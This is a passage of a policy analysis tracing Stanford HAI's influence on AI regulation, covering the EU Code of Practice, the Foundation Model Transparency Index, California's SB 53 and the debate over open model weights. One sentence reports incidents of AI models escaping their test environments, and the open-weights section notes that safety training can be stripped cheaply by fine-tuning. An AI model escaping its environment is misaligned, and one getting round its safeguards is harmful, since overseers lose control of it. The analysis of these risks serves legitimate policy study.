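The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the duties it explains took effect that August. Signing is voluntary, and the Act applies to developers whether or not they sign, but the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta was not on the list, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and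 security, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

### The transparency argument in the United States

Stanford scholars made the same case for disclosure in the United States, using a scorecard that didn't depend on any particular law. CRFM launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from MIT and Princeton in October 2023. The index measures whether a developer discloses each of 100 items, from the sources of its training data to the number of people who use the model. The researchers collect the evidence, score it and let companies contest the result.

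*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

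The changes from year to year are harder to interpret than the rankings. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and much of the rise came from new information the companies disclosed in them. In 2025 the team rewrote many of the questions, added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and had to collect the evidence itself for six of the 13 companies. These changes probably explain part of the fall, but some companies also became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

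Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the first index into the EU Act's transparency rules and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. The claim about the EU Act looks too strong, because the Parliament had written its disclosure duties four months before the index existed, and the final Act dropped most of the public disclosure that earns points on the index. The claim about the bill is more plausible because the bill came after the index and dealt with the same subject, but it is still the researchers' own account. Six House members introduced another bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

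In September 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and set up the expert group that Li co-led. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. Bommasani was a lead writer, and Ho and Liang were senior advisers. The group wrote the report for the state, and HAI did not publish it as one of its own papers.

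The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would explain how they manage the risks of their models, and government and other outsiders could check those explanations. Three weeks after the report appeared, Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), the new provisions draw on the group's recommendations. The bill also included a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, much like the national resource HAI had proposed.

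Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) says the law largely adopted the group's recommendations.

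HAI's claim that the report was a reference point for SB 53 is justified, since Wiener, the bill's author, named it as a source. It is harder to say how far the report changed his mind, because he already wanted to regulate these companies and citing the governor's chosen experts made a second veto more awkward. Industry lobbying also affected the result. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions under pressure from technology companies.

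New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces them to SB 53 and the approach itself to the California report. Cuéllar, who co-led that report and has since joined Anthropic, co-wrote the paper, so its assessment isn't independent.

HAI returned to the subject under its own name in September 2026, with a paper by Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor, advising the California Department of Technology on how to put SB 53's transparency rules into practice. HAI lists the paper as a response to request on its *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page. The department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Under the terms in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it should look for definitions that are simple, that outsiders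 can verify, and that tell developers as early as possible whether the law covers them. These criteria favour computing power and revenue over the measures of impact that CRFM's scholars preferred in 2023.

Reich was also one of four experts who advised on a broader set of state recommendations in November 2026. These would require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had recently signed two laws on independent assessors and auditors of AI. If legislators accept the recommendations, California will have a stronger version of the outside checks that Stanford's scholars failed to get into the EU Act. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test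 environments. These incidents probably changed the politics more than any policy paper did.

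## Open models: the 2023 issue brief and the debate over restricting weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model on their own machines, and its developer can't take the weights back. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, to report on the risks and benefits of releasing weights. On 13 December HAI published an issue brief urging governments to look for better evidence of harm before restricting open models.

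### Degrees of openness

Ten researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Georgetown wrote *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) after a workshop that September. They used a seven-level scale of release, adapted from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, and called a model "open" if its weights were widely available.

| What outsiders get | Example in 2023 | Open? |
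|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Google DeepMind's Flamingo | No |
| Use through a website | Inflection's Pi | No |
| Use through an API, which connects their own software to the model | OpenAI's GPT-4 | No |
| An API that also lets them fine-tune the model, meaning train it further | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | No |
| Weights | Meta's Llama 2 | Yes |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | BigScience's BLOOM | Yes |
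| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX | Yes |

The developer of a closed model can cut off a user who misuses it. Meta can write conditions into Llama 2's licence, but a criminal who has downloaded the model can ignore them. The 2023 issue brief warned against overstating this difference, because people can also get around the safeguards on closed models. HAI published a brief in January 2024 on how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

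### The claimed benefits

Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models spread power, speed up innovation and make the industry more transparent.

A company that keeps its model closed decides what customers may do with it. If many products depend on that model, they share its flaws. Open weights let a small business choose among models and adapt one to its needs. But a later Stanford-led submission to NTIA acknowledged that open models were unlikely to reduce a few companies' control over computing power and specialised chips.

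The innovation argument is strongest for research, because scientists need the weights for much of their work on how models function internally, how to secure them and how to run them cheaply. However, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) quotes comments from the research organisation RAND suggesting that controlled access could provide many of the same benefits at lower risk.

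As evidence that open developers are more transparent, the authors cited the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which open developers scored about 20 points higher on average than closed ones. But releasing weights doesn't oblige a developer to disclose anything about its data or its users, and Meta, the best-known open developer in 2023, had only a middling score in 2025.

### Marginal risk

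The 2023 issue brief's main argument was about marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what already exists. The brief proposed comparing an open model with closed models and with older technologies such as search engines. Showing that a model can explain something dangerous isn't enough to justify a restriction, because an equally good explanation might be available in a library. The brief examined several kinds of misuse and reached very different conclusions about biological weapons and sexual abuse images.

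Several studies had claimed that open models could tell people how to make biological weapons. Bommasani and colleagues replied that the same information was on Wikipedia and in a report from the US National Academies. They added that someone with this information would still need a laboratory, equipment and practical experience to produce a pathogen, and would then have to release it. Bommasani and colleagues thought governments could intervene more effectively at those later stages, for instance by screening customers who order biological sequences.

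In July 2024 NTIA agreed that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than information already on the internet. But the research behind that judgement was limited. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the agency that the studies so far were small, and that none had tested a model deliberately trained on material such as virology papers. The comparison with Wikipedia is also incomplete because, unlike a model, an encyclopedia can't answer a follow-up question about a failed experiment.

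The paper found documented harm from sexual images. People were already using open image generators to make sexual pictures of children and of non-consenting adults. Open models made this easier because closed services could block such requests more effectively and discourage people from trying by monitoring use. NTIA reached the same conclusion, but noted that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

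This harm isn't a reason for the restrictions most often proposed at the time, which would have required licences for models that took a great deal of computing to train. Image generators need far less. The largest version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, had about 3 billion parameters, or weights, when NTIA wrote its report, while Biden's order covered only models with at least tens of billions. In *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, the Princeton co-authors suggested acting against websites instead. They pointed to CivitAI, a platform for sharing image models, where users had been able to offer rewards for models that made pornography of real people.

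The December brief gave each kind of misuse only a paragraph. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which they published in March. An analyst following it would:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
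4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that earlier studies had covered different parts of this list, which helped explain why researchers disagreed so much. *Science* published a shorter version of the policy argument in October 2024.

### Why some rules would weigh more on open developers

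Bommasani and colleagues also objected to rules that don't mention open models but would affect them more than closed ones. They cited a plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as an example of legislation that might make developers liable for harm done with their models. OpenAI can watch how customers use GPT-4 and close their accounts, but Meta can't monitor or cut off people who run a downloaded copy of Llama 2. Such a law would therefore make Meta liable for harm it couldn't prevent, including harm done by people who had altered the model.

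Watermarking rules raised a similar problem. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets software recognise AI-generated content. Someone with the weights could remove the text watermarks available in 2023 by changing the model, so the developer of an open model could not guarantee that the model's output would carry one.

Developers who released their training data also faced a greater risk of being sued than those who used the same material secretly, because copyright owners could see what the data contained. The brief suggested that governments could reduce this unfairness by requiring all developers to disclose their training data in some cases, which fits the case for transparency that Stanford scholars were making in Brussels. It also listed licensing among the harmful proposals, but explained only why licensing would not cover the image generators, not how it would harm open developers.

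The Princeton authors went further, writing that watermarking requirements, together with liability for later harm, would amount to a de facto ban on open models. That argument is persuasive if the law holds developers responsible for every misuse, but less so if it penalises only carelessness, such as releasing a model without testing it. The uneven burden also isn't a sufficient objection on its own. Liability weighs more on open developers because they give up control of their models, which is what worried the senators' side of the debate.

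### The case for holding weights back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had made the opposing case that September in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They accepted that open software had done a great deal of good, but argued that the risks of releasing some models expected in the near future could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should look for other ways to get those benefits.

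The case for restricting weights depends heavily on releases being irreversible. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can change the model or switch it off, but removing released weights from one website achieves little once people have copied them.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. NTIA cited a study in which researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its abilities. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data doesn't guarantee safety either. The Johns Hopkins centre gave the example of Evo, an open model for biological sequences. Within a month of its release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. The example shows how quickly people can add an ability to a model, but it isn't evidence of a planned attack, since those viruses are widely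 used in gene therapy.

Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may find the evidence that would justify restricting a model only after its release. NTIA accepted this point. This delay weakens the case for any policy of waiting for proof, since a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has run the right test.

Bommasani and colleagues answered some of this by saying that limited evidence did not mean there was no risk, and the Princeton authors called for investment in early warning signs. The two sides still disagreed about who should have to prove their case. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to show that open models added risk before restricting them, while critics wanted developers to show that a powerful model was safe before releasing its weights.

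Staged release would be a reasonable compromise. A developer would first offer the model through an API, watch for problems, and release the weights later if none appeared. This takes some time and delays research that needs full access, but it produces evidence while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights. It can't rule out misuse that becomes possible only when people can alter the weights, so the developer would also have to test altered versions itself.

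Marginal risk analysis can also miss the total increase in risk when analysts compare each new model only with the last one. If ten releases each make an attack slightly easier, each could look acceptable beside its predecessor, although their combined effect might be large. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, would avoid this.

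### NTIA's report

In March 2024 scholars from HAI, CRFM, RegLab and other institutions submitted the *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (Stanford HAI, 2024). They asked the agency to support the benefits of open models while studying their marginal risks further, and defined those risks by the same two comparisons as the December brief.

NTIA received 332 comments and reported in July. It advised the government not to restrict weights for now, because the evidence didn't justify restrictions but didn't rule out a future need for them. It recommended that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed one. It also recommended testing leading closed models in particular, since open models tended to catch up with them within months or years. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the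 capacity to do much of this.

An appendix illustrates how a threshold might work. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make one from legally unrestricted materials, the government should consider limiting access to the models or the materials.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology or smaller AI models. These tests closely follow the Stanford comparisons. For future models, NTIA also counted only the risk they would add to that from weights already in circulation, since a new restriction can't recall those. It warned that the existence of one unsafe model didn't justify releasing another.

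The report's 286 notes show where these ideas came from. Of these, 29 cite work by Stanford institutions or the March 2024 paper that Kapoor and Bommasani led. Four of those 29 cite the Stanford Internet Observatory, a separate group that studied online abuse. One note cites both the paper and the submission, so the figures below add up to 30.

| Source | Notes citing it | Main use in the report |
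|---|---|---|
| Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 paper | 15 | Marginal risk, cyberattacks, abuse images, competition and research |
| AI Index 2024 | 4 | The state of the industry and the pace of change |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 4 | AI-generated images of child abuse |
| Stanford-led submission, March 2024 | 3 | Marginal risk, competition and research |
| CRFM publications | 2 | The term "foundation model" and data on model sizes |
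| HAI's December 2023 brief | 1 | Openness as a matter of degree |
| HAI news article | 1 | The limits of safeguards |

NTIA cited the December brief only for its scale of release, adapted from Solaiman. The report's argument about marginal risk came from the paper and the submission, and NTIA quoted the paper's definition in its chapter on harm to society. That quotation is much better evidence of influence than a general similarity.

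Many others had made the same argument to the agency. One note quotes 17 submissions in favour of looking at marginal risk, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, also wanted the debate to focus on marginal risk. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) opposed restrictions for a different reason. It compared them to past attempts to control encryption and predicted that they would slow innovation without reducing risk. Some of these groups probably got the idea of marginal risk from the Stanford and Princeton scholars, and the Johns Hopkins centre credited Kapoor by name. But companies such as Meta also had a commercial reason to favour a test that made restrictions harder to justify. NTIA might well have reached the same recommendation without Stanford's submission, though probably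 not in the same terms.

HAI made the argument again that September, in comments on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for preventing misuse. It asked the institute to keep open release possible unless there was evidence of marginal risk, and to write guidance for other companies in the supply chain. The revised draft of January 2025 emphasised marginal risk and covered the supply chain. HAI's claim that US officials "widely adopted" its framework is somewhat overstated but has a real basis, since two federal bodies used the idea. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later encouraged open models too, mainly to promote innovation and national advantage.

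### Evidence since 2024

Later evidence has weakened the brief's account of biological risk. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote 322 questions for their *Virology Capabilities Test*, covering practical laboratory problems that are hard to solve with a web search. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. These results undermine the claim that models only repeat what is on Wikipedia, though answering questions is still much easier than growing a virus.

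A month later, Anthropic put stricter protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. The protections included filters that block dangerous answers, but a developer can't enforce such filters once it has released the weights. Both o3 and Opus 4 were closed, but NTIA had advised officials to treat closed models as a preview of open ones, and newer models are considerably stronger than either.

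Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model's risks by training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). After this training, it still did worse than o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models. The results helped persuade OpenAI to release it. Bommasani and colleagues had called for this kind of test, and it addressed the critics' worry about waiting until after a release. But because the test used other companies' recent open models as a baseline, it is open to the objection that small increases add up.

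Evidence on hacking supports both sides of the debate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Keeping the weights private had not prevented the attacks, which supports the brief's warning about closed models. But Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which no developer could have done if the hackers had run an open model on their own computers.

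The other large change is in who makes open models. In 2024 NTIA thought many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, and it warned that restrictions would do little if other capable countries did not adopt them too. In December 2025 Stanford HAI published *Beyond DeepSeek*, an issue brief by Caroline Meinhardt and colleagues on China's open models and their spread around the world. A US ban on releasing weights would now remove less risk, because users could turn to a Chinese model. As those models spread, companies and government agencies also risk becoming dependent on a model from a rival country. The 2023 brief did not address this risk, and its test, which concerns people misusing a model, is of little help in assessing it.
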